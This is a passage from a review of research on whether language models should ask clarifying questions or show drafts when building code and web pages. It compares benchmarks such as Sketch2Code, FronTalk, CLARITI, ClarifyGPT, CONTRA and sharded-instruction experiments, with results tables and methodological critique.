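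### Different instructions

Another possible cause is the prompt. In the multi-turn frontend condition, Zhou and colleagues tell the model that the problem is "highly personalized". This implies that the obvious guess may be wrong, which could change what the model writes even if the user's answers give it no new information. For example, it might write a version of recognize_tribe that accepts either a list or a dictionary. The appendix does not include the prompt for single-turn production, so readers cannot check whether those models received a similar warning.

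The frontend prompt also contains instructions that directly affect how the page looks. It tells the model to write long, realistic sentences about the business and to take any pictures from one address, which always supplies the same image. Zhou and colleagues' published code replaces the picture addresses in the reference pages too, presumably with that same image. A model that follows the picture instruction would therefore match the reference more closely without any feedback. If the single-turn prompt lacked this instruction, part of the gain in similarity would come from the instruction rather than from the drafts.

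A difference in wording is unlikely to explain most of the gain on code, because a warning can make a model more careful but cannot supply the name of a key or the value of a threshold. As in *Ambig-SWE*, though, the models had instructions to ask, so the gain may be smaller in everyday use.

### A user who can read the answer

The simulated user can see the finished function, so it can give the exact name of a key or value of a threshold, whereas a person who asks for a program often has only a rough idea of how it should work. This difference is probably the most important reason for caution about the size of the gain. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge it, but argue that a definite target makes the scoring much more reliable.

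The same choice makes guessing unusually hard. The hidden tests supply data in a format that Llama 3.1 70B invented, and a model working in one pass cannot look that format up. In a real project, a coding agent could often find the format in a file, and a chatbot user might paste in a few lines of their data, so asking about it would help less.

Mistakes by the simulated user, on the other hand, may have made the gain smaller. The user withheld the threshold from one model and sent GPT-4o replies that stopped in the middle of a word. Kong and colleagues measured how much the choice of user matters for a Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained. The average of its success rate and its share of tests passed was 48.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the user, 48.3% when GPT-4o-mini had stricter instructions, and 50.2% with the stronger GPT-4.1. The improvement of about two points is small compared with the gains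 in the 2025 experiment, although a model trained with one simulated user may have learned to cope with that user's faults.

### The score with every detail

With up to ten rounds of questions, GPT-4o still failed on about 60% of the backend tasks. Zhou and colleagues did not measure a fully specified baseline, so the share of the loss that the questions recovered is unknown. If GPT-4o would solve 90% of the tasks with a complete description, its questions recovered about a third of the loss:

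(40.4 − 16.2) ÷ (90 − 16.2) = 0.33

If it would solve only 60%, they recovered more than half:

(40.4 − 16.2) ÷ (60 − 16.2) = 0.55

The functions are short, which suggests that the higher baseline is closer to the truth. But some of the tests may be faulty, and a function that follows a complete description could still fail them. To measure the baseline, someone would have to describe each of the 1,000 functions in words, in enough detail to determine the correct output for every test. The reference function cannot serve as the description because a model could copy it.

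## Web design: asking questions compared with showing drafts

ColBench paired questions with code and drafts with web pages, so it cannot show whether questions or drafts work better on the same task. *Sketch2Code* (Li and colleagues, October 2024) had already compared the two by having the same models turn the same sketches into web pages, either by asking questions or by showing drafts. Drafts improved the pages much more, but a large part of the difference probably arose because the models chose their questions poorly.

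### One sketch, two kinds of turn

Li and colleagues hired 21 people with design experience to sketch 484 real web pages by hand. Some pages were sketched by more than one person, which gave 731 sketches in all. A box with an X stands for an image, and a wavy line stands for text. Conversations use roughly 50,000 tokens per sketch, so the multi-turn tests use a random sample of 50 sketches.

The model receives a sketch and all the text for the page. When it works from feedback, it first builds a page. GPT-4o, playing the user, then compares a screenshot of that page with the reference page and describes in one sentence what to change. When the model asks questions instead, the simulated user answers each one in a sentence and never sees a draft. Both methods run for up to five rounds, and the model builds a page after each one. Li and colleagues score every page for visual similarity and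 for layout similarity, which ignores wording and colour.

A two-point gain in layout score is larger than it sounds, because scores tend to be low even when people find the layout similar to the target. GPT-4o averaged only 19 out of 100 when it worked from the sketch alone, but hired raters judged 30% of its layouts a close match to the target and another 58% a loose match.

The two versions of the task also differ in whether the model sees its earlier page. With feedback, that page stays in the conversation, so the model can keep what was right. With questions, the published prompt for building the page contains the sketch, the text and the answers so far, but not the earlier page. The model starts again each time, so a page can get worse for reasons unrelated to the latest answer. Layout scores did vary more from round to round with questions (a standard deviation of 7 to 12 points, against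 about 5 with feedback).

The model builds a page after every answer, so the experiment also does not test asking a block of questions before the first draft. The last page is probably close to what the model would build that way, since it draws on all the answers.

### Five rounds of each

The table shows how many points three of the models gained between their first page and the page after five rounds.

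| Model | Visual similarity, feedback | Visual similarity, questions | Layout similarity, feedback | Layout similarity, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +4.0 | +1.3 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +3.4 | +1.2 | +2.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +2.6 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +0.3 |

Feedback raised visual similarity by up to 7.1 points and layout similarity by up to 2.7 points across all the commercial models. Two small open models could not hold the conversation. When told to ask about a sketch, one of them listed more than 300 questions.

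The few gains from questions came mostly in the first two rounds. Claude 3 Opus's layout score rose from 16.5 to 19.2 in two rounds, then fell to 15.3 by the fifth. Gemini 1.5 Pro often stopped asking early. The gains are also close to the experiment's noise. GPT-4o's first pages, which it made before any exchange, scored 82.3 in the feedback run and 81.0 in the question run, a difference about as large as its total gain from five rounds of questions.

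Feedback also had diminishing returns, with half of GPT-4o's visual gain coming in the first round. Much of that gain was in colour. Its colour score rose by 9 points with feedback but by less than 1 with questions, although it could have asked what colour the page should be.

Bad answers from the simulated user probably don't explain the gap. Hired raters found 86.7% of the answers faithful to the reference page and 83.3% of the feedback accurate. But the raters did not agree well with each other about the answers, so the 86.7% figure is rough.

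### Better questions

Li and colleagues then replaced the models' questions with questions from people. Five professional user interface designers wrote questions about 100 sketches and gave written feedback on 100 pages that models had made. The table gives the average change in score after one message.

| Message | Visual similarity | Layout similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Question written by a model | −1.12 | +0.74 |
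| Question written by an expert | +0.58 | +1.49 |
| Feedback from the simulated user | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| Feedback from an expert | +1.62 | +0.98 |

Expert questions did better than model questions on both measures. Compared with feedback, they did less for visual similarity but more for layout. These averages are not very precise. The models' questions lowered visual similarity here, but in the five-round experiment they had raised it by 0.1 to 0.3 points per round.

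The experts mostly asked about the overall style and layout of the page. The models tended to ask irrelevant questions or ask where particular pieces of text should go, which the sketch already shows fairly well. Half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's questions were irrelevant or asked for information it already had, and it never asked about styling.

Some questions also failed because GPT-4o and the simulated user were talking about different things. GPT-4o asked about "the three sections at the bottom" of one sketch, meaning three boxes with links to social media. The simulated user thought it meant three links to related posts and gave their titles. In another conversation, GPT-4o asked about four boxes that were not in the sketch, and the simulated user described four headings instead. Misunderstandings like these are probably why questions about small components sometimes made the page worse.

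In the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues report telling GPT-4o to ask about colours and styling first. Five rounds of questions then raised visual similarity by 3.6 points and layout similarity by 1.8. The changes were +1.3 and −0.4 without that instruction, and +4.0 and +0.8 with feedback on drafts. They also tried telling it to ask about layout or text first, and styling worked best, so choosing that result slightly overstates the benefit of such instructions. Even so, one line of advice about what to ask removed most of the gap between questions and drafts, because GPT-4o could use the answers but had been asking for the wrong information.

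### Why designers preferred the agent that asks

Li and colleagues also interviewed eight professional designers, who tried an agent based on GPT-4o. Seven strongly preferred the version that asks questions, even though it produced smaller gains in the benchmark. They said the other version required them to specify every detail themselves, whereas questions let them concentrate on one point at a time. Five mentioned that the agent sometimes caught an ambiguity in the sketch that they would have missed, and three liked being guided through the design decisions.

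The similarity scores don't account for any of this. A simulated user can compare two screenshots and give feedback without getting tired. Eight people are too few to show how common the preference is, and professional designers may find it easier than most people to answer a question about styling. A client with no design vocabulary might prefer to look at a page.

Six of the eight also wanted to select or edit parts of the page directly, for example with the mouse, because it is hard to identify a component in words. In *FronTalk*, the 2026 benchmark of web design by conversation, the simulated user can similarly draw on a screenshot of the page instead of writing. Most models did much worse with the drawings, but the drawings conveyed only 76% of what the simulated user was supposed to ask for. Qwen3-VL-30B passed 54.1% of the tests with written instructions and 39.1% with drawn ones,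 but it reached 53.1% when a stronger model did the drawing.

### Noticing a fault and describing a page

One explanation for the advantage of drafts is that people notice a fault in a page more easily than they can describe the page in advance. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 interactive AI systems, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) connect this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". They also point out that when a detail is missing, the user may not care about it, may have an answer and not have given it, or may form an answer only on seeing the alternatives. Asking a question works well when the user already has an answer, but is less useful when the user has not formed one.

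This explanation cannot apply to *Sketch2Code*, because the simulated user had the reference page, which settles every colour and position, and could describe them whenever the model asked. Feedback probably did better there because the user could see both pages and point out what was wrong, so the model did not have to work out what it was missing. That fits the result with styling questions, where the model did well once someone had told it where to look.

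Evidence on whether people recognize what they want when they see it has to come from human users, and it is mixed. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates small interfaces, such as a trip planner, and places questions and alternative designs inside them. Twelve people used it over 36 sessions. They rated 169 of the preferences that came up, and said that 63% of these had emerged from seeing the prompt in the page and had not already been on their mind. This suggests that many preferences form only when people have something to look at. However, the figure is self-reported, and people were reacting to a question attached to a draft, so it is weak evidence about drafts on their own.

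The same work contains evidence against relying on a finished draft. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues showed ten people polished interfaces and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests, but several said they would not have thought to ask for changes. One said that shadows and rounded corners made a page look like a finished product. Another said that after seeing one version, "nothing better comes to mind". In the later study, participants felt that rough sketches were more open to change. A model that shows a polished page may therefore get less feedback than one that shows a wireframe, and users who say nothing will not always approve of the page.

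Users who notice a fault still have to say what to do about it. *IdeaBlocks* (2025), a study of graphic design with image generators, found that people had trouble putting a visual direction into words and still struggled to explain what to change after seeing the results. Some faults are also hard to see. *Brief2Design* (2026) tested a tool that shows preview images of its suggestions, and participants had concerns about the previews for abstract matters such as composition.

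Questions can also help people form preferences. Participants who used *ToMigo* (2026), a design tool that asks clarifying questions, said the questions made them think about things they had not considered, and one said their intentions became "crisper and clearer and narrower". Those who used a comparison system that did not ask questions mainly reacted to the images it produced and adjusted details. If this pattern is general, people who start with a draft may get the details right without examining the basic idea.

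### Forgotten requests

Another drawback of drafts in longer conversations is that each new version can break something that already worked. *FronTalk* measures this in 100 conversations of ten turns each. The simulated user starts with a basic site, such as a family blog, and asks for additions at every turn: "like" buttons on the comments, then a large banner, then a list of related posts. The requests are detailed, at about 94 words per turn, so finding out what the user wants is less difficult than preserving it in later versions.

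forgetting rate = 1 − (tests for earlier requests that the final page passes ÷ tests that the pages passed when the user made those requests)

In one example, the model built the banner correctly in the fifth turn. In the eighth, it rewrote the file that controls the site's appearance and left out the banner's design, although nothing in the new request conflicted with it. Across the 20 models in the benchmark, forgetting rates ranged from about 4% to more than 40%.

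*FronTalk* proposes a method called AceCoder to reduce forgetting by having the model check its own work. After each draft, the model operates the page as a visitor would, tests it against every instruction so far, and rebuilds it using a list of the faults it found. The headline result, that forgetting fell from between 8.0% and 28.2% to nearly zero, holds for written instructions, where the rates for three models fell from 18–28% to 1.5% or less. The benefit was much smaller with drawn instructions, where GPT-4o's rate fell only from 8.0% to 7.2%.

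With written instructions, self-checking also raised the share of tests that GPT-4o's final pages passed from 56.0% to 65.3%. Just repeating all the earlier instructions at each turn produced about two-thirds of that improvement, raising the share to 62.3%.

The effect of spreading ten requests over ten turns instead of sending them in one message depends heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.0% of the tests over ten turns and 57.2% with one message. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 77.5% with one message but 45.5% over ten turns, because its work got worse as the conversation went on.

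### Users who volunteer less

*FronTalk* also tested GPT-4o with less forthcoming users. Its pass rate was 56.0% when the user gave detailed instructions, 23.9% when the user only answered questions, and 16.4% when the user said very little and chose among options that the model offered. The lowest rate thus came from choosing among options, which is the purest form of recognition. One reason is that a choice among four options conveys at most two bits, while the answer to an open question can convey much more. *FronTalk* did not include a condition in which GPT-4o had to guess what the user wanted, so these figures do not show how much the answers or choices helped.

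Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, restrict the user even further. In each of 20 rounds, the model submits a complete page and one yes-or-no question about how the page compares with the target. All six models scored higher than they had after a single round, but the gains were small for 20 rounds. Grok-4.1-fast gained the most, from 53.2 to 57.1, and Kimi-k2 gained 0.15. The scores also depend on which model judges. With a different judge, which also wrote the opening descriptions, Grok-4.1-fast scored 31.

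In all these experiments the researchers decided how the model would interact, but *InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) let the agent choose whether to question the user, write code, inspect its own page or submit it. The agents asked little, with the nine models averaging between 0.01 and 0.94 rounds of questions per website. For every model, fewer than 40% of the questions uncovered a hidden requirement. The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, met 38.8% of the requirements (weighted by difficulty) and asked about one question per hundred sites. GPT-4.1-mini asked the most and met 29.4%, but it is a weaker model, so its lower score does not show that its questions were useless.

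Inspecting the page did not make up for failing to ask questions. Agents that inspected their pages more often were not clearly more successful, unlike the models that used AceCoder. This is probably because AceCoder checks a page against requests the user has made, while these agents wrote their own checklists. An agent that wrongly assumes the user wants a white background will check for one, and the page will pass. Wang and colleagues found that sparse requests lowered performance the most. Qwen3.6-Plus met 53.7% of the requirements when the user buried them in irrelevant chatter and 26.5% when the user left out most of the details.

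## Code: how much of the loss from missing details questions recover

The ColBench results don't include the score the models would have reached with a complete description. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured that score for bug reports. Their coding agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs when the reports were missing details and 41.6% when they were complete. With the answers to about three questions per report, it fixed 36.8%. The questions therefore recovered three-quarters of the loss from the missing details.

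### Asking about bug reports

The reports come from SWE-bench Verified, the same set of 500 that *Ambig-SWE* uses. GPT-5 marked which of the six kinds of detail each report contained, such as the error or the behaviour the user wants. It then rewrote each report, leaving out a random selection of the kinds it had marked. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites by hand.

One model reads the shortened report and writes all its questions in a single message. GPT-5 answers them from the full report. A coding agent built on Seed OSS 36B, an open model from ByteDance, then receives the shortened report with the answers and writes the fix. The coding agent is always the same, so any difference in success comes from the questions or from chance. The table gives the results on 250 reports.

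| Source of the questions | Questions per report | Success rate (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6 | 69 |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8 | 75 |
| No questions, full report | 0 | 41.6 | 100 |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to ask questions. They report that it reaches 88% of the performance on fully specified tasks (36.8 against 41.6). An agent that asks nothing already reaches 54% by that measure. CLARITI recovers 75% of the performance lost to missing details.

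CLARITI's questions led to 92 fixes and GPT-5's to 89, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CLARITI had a clearer advantage in the number of questions, needing two fewer per report. The coding agent failed on 58% of the bugs even when it had every detail, so most of its failures were not caused by missing information.

The percentages in *Ambig-SWE* also have to be read carefully. Its coding agents asked their own questions, though Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that they rarely did so unless the prompt required it. All six models improved significantly. The reported gain of "up to 74%" is relative, so a rise from 20% to 35% would count as 75%. With questions, the models reached between 54% and 89% of their Full scores, but the paper also describes a figure of this kind as a share of the performance gap, which would be a much stronger result.

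### Which details mattered most

To find out which details the agent needed, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran it on 700 shortened reports without letting it ask questions. Its success rate was 23.7%, against 43.8% with the full versions. They then fitted statistical models that predict success from the kinds of detail in a report, and calculated a Shapley value for each kind. This value is the average change in the prediction when that kind of detail is added to different combinations of the others.

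Information about the error had the largest value (0.18), followed by details of how to build the fix (0.10). The behaviour the user wants (0.06) and outside documents (0.04) ranked lower. This order makes sense, since an error message often gives the file or line where the program failed. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the predictions behind the ranking may be weak. The paper reports that they were over 80% accurate, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. If only 23.7% of the attempts succeeded, however, always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time.

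Missing error information caused the largest loss, and it was also the most common gap. According to the paper's table, it was missing from 65% of the 112 naturally vague reports that the researchers studied, while the desired behaviour was missing from 33%. The paper's text swaps these two figures and concludes that the most common gap is not the one that causes the largest loss.

A missing detail should matter less when the agent can find it in the code, and *Ambig-SWE* has some evidence of this. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where the simulated user told it which files to change and 38% of the others. For Qwen 3 Coder, a stronger coding model, the figures were 52% and 55%. It often searched the code again after the user had told it where to look. Each comparison is between different issues, so the results may partly reflect which issues prompted the question.

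### Questions a user can answer

Asking about an important detail doesn't help if the user doesn't know it. *Asking What Matters* calls a question answerable if only the full report contains the answer, redundant if the shortened report also contains it, and unanswerable if neither report does.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared answerable and unanswerable questions asked by GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The answerable ones tended to request something the user could see or copy, such as a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash). A user probably can't describe the "middleware execution order". Answerable questions also tended to ask for exact values, such as the Python version, and to keep the request small, for example by asking for a ten-line script that shows the fault rather than a description of the entire architecture. Users can also run a test command and paste the output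 more easily than they can predict the effects of reorganizing the code. The differences were statistically significant but small.

Only about 37% of the questions from each of GPT-5 and CLARITI were answerable, so GPT-5 got roughly 1.9 useful answers per report from its five questions and CLARITI got 1.1 from its three. A real user might answer more, because they could run a command when asked, whereas the simulated user knows only what the original reporter wrote down. But a real user who sends a vague report may not have all the details in the full version.

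### Training CLARITI

The obvious way to train a model to ask good questions is to reward it whenever the agent then fixes the bug. That would require a complete run of the coding agent for every set of questions, which is too expensive, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues used four cheaper scores. Another model, Qwen3 32B, judges each set of questions:

non-redundancy = 1 − share of questions that the shortened report already answers

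diversity = 1 − share of questions that resemble one another or recent questions about other reports

answerability = share of questions that the full report answers

relevance = average weight of the kinds of detail the questions ask about

The weights in the last score come from the Shapley values, so a question about the error counts the most. The reward is the average of all four scores, but a set of questions that falls below one half on non-redundancy or diversity scores zero on the later ones. Without this rule, the model could ask for the exit code when the report already says the build fails with exit code 1, and score perfectly on answerability without learning anything.

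The model first learned to imitate 3,000 example sets of questions. It then wrote eight sets for each of 1,000 other reports, and the training made sets with above-average rewards more likely. None of these reports came from the projects in the test.

Afterwards, 26% of CLARITI's questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. One report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduces the fault, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or "TeX glue", a detail of how the typesetting program stretches lines. For another report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none.

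To see which parts of the reward mattered, the researchers trained versions without some of them.

| Training | Questions per report | Answerable (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.5 | 38 | 24.2 |
| Without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 34 | 24.4 |
| Without the relevance reward | 2.2 | 39 | 32.0 |
| All four rewards | 3.0 | 37 | 36.8 |

Dropping the answerability reward removed nearly all of the benefit, leaving success only two points above that of an agent with no questions. The paper's explanation is that unanswerable questions lower success by filling the agent's input with useless text. Other results don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5 nano asked twice as many questions, and the same share were answerable, yet its questions raised success to 29.6%. The version trained without the answerability reward and the one trained without the relevance reward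 each got about 0.85 answers per report, but their success rates differ by almost eight points. The content of the answers may explain the difference, or it may partly be chance, since another training run with the same rewards could give a different result.

### Building software from scratch

An agent fixing a reported bug can learn a lot from the existing code. In *SWE-Clar*, the benchmark based on freelance jobs, the agent builds new software and starts with less information. It questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then works alone. Li and colleagues ran two models in all three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the 100 projects without questions, 49% with questions and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for Luna and 52% for Flash.

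The gains of 43 and 34 points are far larger than those for bug reports, mainly because guessing almost never worked. The acceptance tests start the program in a particular way and require specific inputs and output formats. An agent that guesses any of these wrong can fail even if the rest of its program is good. The instructions also told the agents to ask about these details.

The scoring affects the share recovered. Each project has about five requirements, and the agent fails the project if it gets one of them wrong. Counted separately, Luna met 37.5% of the requirements without questions, 82.7% with them and 93.2% with complete information. By this count, the same conversations recovered 81% of the loss:

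(82.7 − 37.5) ÷ (93.2 − 37.5) = 0.81

When the nine models stopped asking questions, the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The models could sometimes work out the rest from the files they had.

### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Some methods use the model's uncertainty to decide when to ask. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) has the model write several programs for the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the request is probably unclear, and the model asks about the difference. If the outputs match, it returns a program without asking. When ten people answered the questions, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python tasks rose from 71.0% to 80.8%.

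The method assumes that an unclear request leads to different programs. Richter and Papadakis (2026) show in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that it often doesn't. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts all agreed, as in the earlier case where every candidate tokenizer used lowercase. They returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests required the largest whole number. Richter and Papadakis call this "detrimental semantic collapse".

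GPT-4.1-mini was tested on ambiguous versions of 378 short coding tasks, with another model answering its questions. It solved 36.4% of them without asking questions, 46.8% after one question and 51.3% after about four. It solved 75.8% when given the original, clearer descriptions, so about four questions recovered 38% of the loss. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, it settled on a single wrong reading at the start and never asked a question.

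Even when the model asked a question, it could ask about the wrong thing. For example, two programs may rest on the same basic misunderstanding and differ only in how they handle an empty list. The model then asks about empty lists, and the answer settles that difference but doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

Writing more programs helps, but slowly. If the model chooses the right reading one time in ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten attempts will all miss it. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 identical attempts to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of further attempts would differ. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, making that many attempts at each of the 378 tasks would cost over $391, compared with $13 for ten attempts each.

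### Better questions, small gains

In *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model lists possible questions before writing any code and invents two plausible answers to each. It discards questions that the request already answers or that are unrelated to the program's behaviour. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs reliably give different outputs.

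For the tokenizer, this check would keep a question about capital letters but discard one about variable names. The method also lets the model consider an interpretation it would never choose on its own, as long as it generates the question.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the test, *ClarifyCodeBench*, by removing one to three details from each of 419 competition problems. In one problem, the program must output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The simulated user replies helpfully only if a question matches one the researchers prepared. Otherwise it replies that there is no ambiguity on that point.

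CONTRA found many more of the missing details, but the programs hardly improved. The table shows the percentage of prepared questions that each method asked and the percentage of final programs that succeeded. In "direct prompting", the model decides for itself whether to ask. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent to review that decision.

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro: details found | Gemini 3.1 Pro: success | GPT-5.5: details found | GPT-5.5: success |
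|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 31.8 | 56.1 | 15.1 | 62.5 |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.1 | 55.5 | 20.3 | 63.7 |
| ClarifyGPT | 17.7 | 53.4 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| CONTRA | 44.3 | 57.3 | 36.7 | 64.6 |

CONTRA beat direct prompting by 1.2 points with Gemini and 2.1 with GPT-5.5, a difference of fewer than ten problems in each case. With Gemini, both ClarifyGPT and Ask-or-Assume did worse than direct prompting. ClarifyGPT found barely half as many missing details as direct prompting, which explains its lower score. Ask-or-Assume found slightly more, so its lower score may be due to chance.

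The model in the direct prompting condition could already ask questions, so the improvement of a point or two measures the benefit of asking better questions, not of asking at all. Fang and colleagues do not report how these two models score when they guess or when they are given complete requirements, so the improvement could recover a small part of a large loss from missing details or most of a small loss.

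The *ClarifyCodeBench* paper gives scores with complete requirements for older models, and they are 8 to 20 points higher than the scores with questions. But the two sets of scores may come from different problems. All the complete-requirement scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 80, and the benchmark includes a separate set of 80 complete problems. If the scores come from that set, part of the gap may be due to a difference in problem difficulty.

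The paper's evidence that models ask too few questions is stronger. The problems were missing 1.65 details on average, but GPT-5 asked only 0.70 questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than 0.3. When two details were missing, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

Fang and colleagues also built a version of CONTRA that reports assumptions after the code is written, as a plugin for Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. On 40 small tasks, a separate review of the code found that the assistant's own report had left out 116 of 262 decisions. The user can then object to a choice without answering questions beforehand, but has to read a longer report.

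### Missing goals, context and constraints

The kind of missing information also affects whether an agent asks at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-BENCH* on 48 tasks, not all of them programming, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task has a full version and six weaker ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The context includes, for example, which data source to use, and the constraints include which files the agent must not open.

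Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the figures in the last two columns (in per cent and percentage points) are estimates of what answers would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked for information, Huang and colleagues replaced its result with the same system's average result on the full version of the task.

| What was unclear | Observed success | Estimated success with answers | Estimated gain |
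|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0 | 31.6 | 6.6 |
| Goal, missing | 12.5 | 36.6 | 24.1 |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8 | 34.4 | 6.6 |
| Context, missing | 19.4 | 29.1 | 9.6 |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 33.7 | 36.8 | 3.1 |
| Constraint, missing | 0.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With full information, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. The estimates favor agents that asked, because they assume that a single request recovers every missing detail and that the agent then works as well as if it had known them all from the start. The gains are still mostly small because few agents asked. Averaged over the six weaker versions, request rates were 9% to 11% in three of the four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 27% in the fourth.

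An agent can easily notice a missing goal because it doesn't know what to produce, but nothing in the request shows that a prohibition is missing. When the request left out an important restriction, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full information, but they broke the restriction in every task they finished. A user who cares about such a rule is better off stating it at the start, because the agent is unlikely to ask.

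### Why the gains differ so much

The table brings together the results from studies with all three conditions. All figures except the gain are percentages.

| Study and task | No questions | With questions | All details | Gain in points | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, bug reports (CLARITI) | 22.4 | 36.8 | 41.6 | 14.4 | 75 |
| Li and colleagues, new software (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 6.0 | 49.0 | 75.0 | 43.0 | 62 |
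| Li and colleagues, new software (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 5.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 34.0 | 52 |
| Richter and Papadakis, short tasks, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 14.9 | 38 |
| Richter and Papadakis, short tasks, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 18.6 | 43 |
| Richter and Papadakis, short tasks, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 75.8 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Richter and Papadakis, short tasks with examples | 71.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 11.5 | 91 |
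| Richter and Papadakis, competition problems | 25.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 41 |

Much of the variation in the gains comes from how far scores fell when details were removed. Removing details lowered Luna's score by 69 points on new software but GPT-4.1-mini's by only 3 points on competition problems, so questions could not have recovered much there. Those problems come with sample inputs and outputs, which supply some of the missing details. The examples in the short tasks do the same, and questions recovered nearly all of a fairly small loss on those tasks.

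The possible gain also depends on the choice of tasks. The coding agent in *Asking What Matters* could fix only 42% of the bugs even when given full reports, and answers cannot help much with a bug that is too hard for the agent. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, avoids this problem by keeping only tasks that its reference models can solve with complete information. This selection makes the effect of missing details easier to see, but also larger than it would be in a mixture of easy and impossible tasks.

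Tests on familiar tasks can understate the loss from missing details. The bug reports in SWE-bench are public, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues found in *Ambig-SWE* that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps from what it already knew about the projects. A model that has memorized the original report has less need to ask questions, but it could not have memorized a client's private requirements for new software.

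The simulated users also differ in how much they help. In *SWE-Clar*, the client can answer broad questions and correct the agent's proposals, and the supervisor's checks corrected wrong replies to about 6% of all questions. The user in *ClarifyCodeBench* has only one to three prepared answers and denies that anything else is unclear. A sensible question the researchers did not anticipate can therefore leave the model more confident in a wrong assumption.

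## The same details given at different times

The experiments on bug reports and new software show how much worse a model performs when details are missing and how much it recovers by asking, but not whether the timing of the answers matters. A model probably benefits more from learning that the user wants to keep capital letters before it has written any code than after it has written 50 lines that assume the opposite. To measure the effect of timing, researchers have to supply the same details in every condition and change only when the model receives them.

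### One request in several pieces

Laban and colleagues took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces they call "shards". For example, one instruction is to write a Python function that takes a list of deposits and withdrawals and checks whether the balance ever drops below zero. In the split version, the user first asks for a function called below_zero that checks whether an account ever goes negative. Other shards add that the input is a list of whole numbers, that the balance starts at zero, and that the function should return True or False. Two more give examples. The first shard always states the overall aim, and the others can come in any order.

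GPT-4o proposed how to split each instruction into pieces, and the researchers reviewed and edited the splits by hand. They then gave a model all the pieces of each instruction in one message, and rejected the instruction if the model scored below 80% of its score on the original, since the pieces had probably lost some information. This left 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks, which include writing Python functions, database queries and calls to other software. The researchers delivered these instructions in five ways.

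| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
| Concat | All the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list |
| Sharded | At most one new piece per message |
| Snowball | One new piece per message, with all the earlier pieces repeated |
| Recap | The Sharded conversation, then a final message that repeats every piece |

In the Sharded condition, a simulated user picks the piece that best fits the conversation, so a model that asks about the input gets the piece about the input. Nobody tells the model that more details are coming. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user runs out of pieces. Laban and colleagues score the model on its best attempt, which favors Sharded because a request in five pieces allows up to five attempts, while Full allows one.

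### How much the split costs

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each of the Full, Concat and Sharded conditions. On average, Sharded scores were 39% lower than Full scores. Concat scores were only 4.9% lower, so cutting up and rewording the instructions explains only a little of the Sharded loss. The table gives the percentage success rates for writing Python functions.

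| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Average of all 15 models | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

On Python functions, GPT-4o lost 27 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 12. The average model lost 21 points, or 30% of its Full score, compared with 39% overall. Scores fell more on other tasks, such as database queries, where GPT-4o dropped from 93.6 to 42.3.

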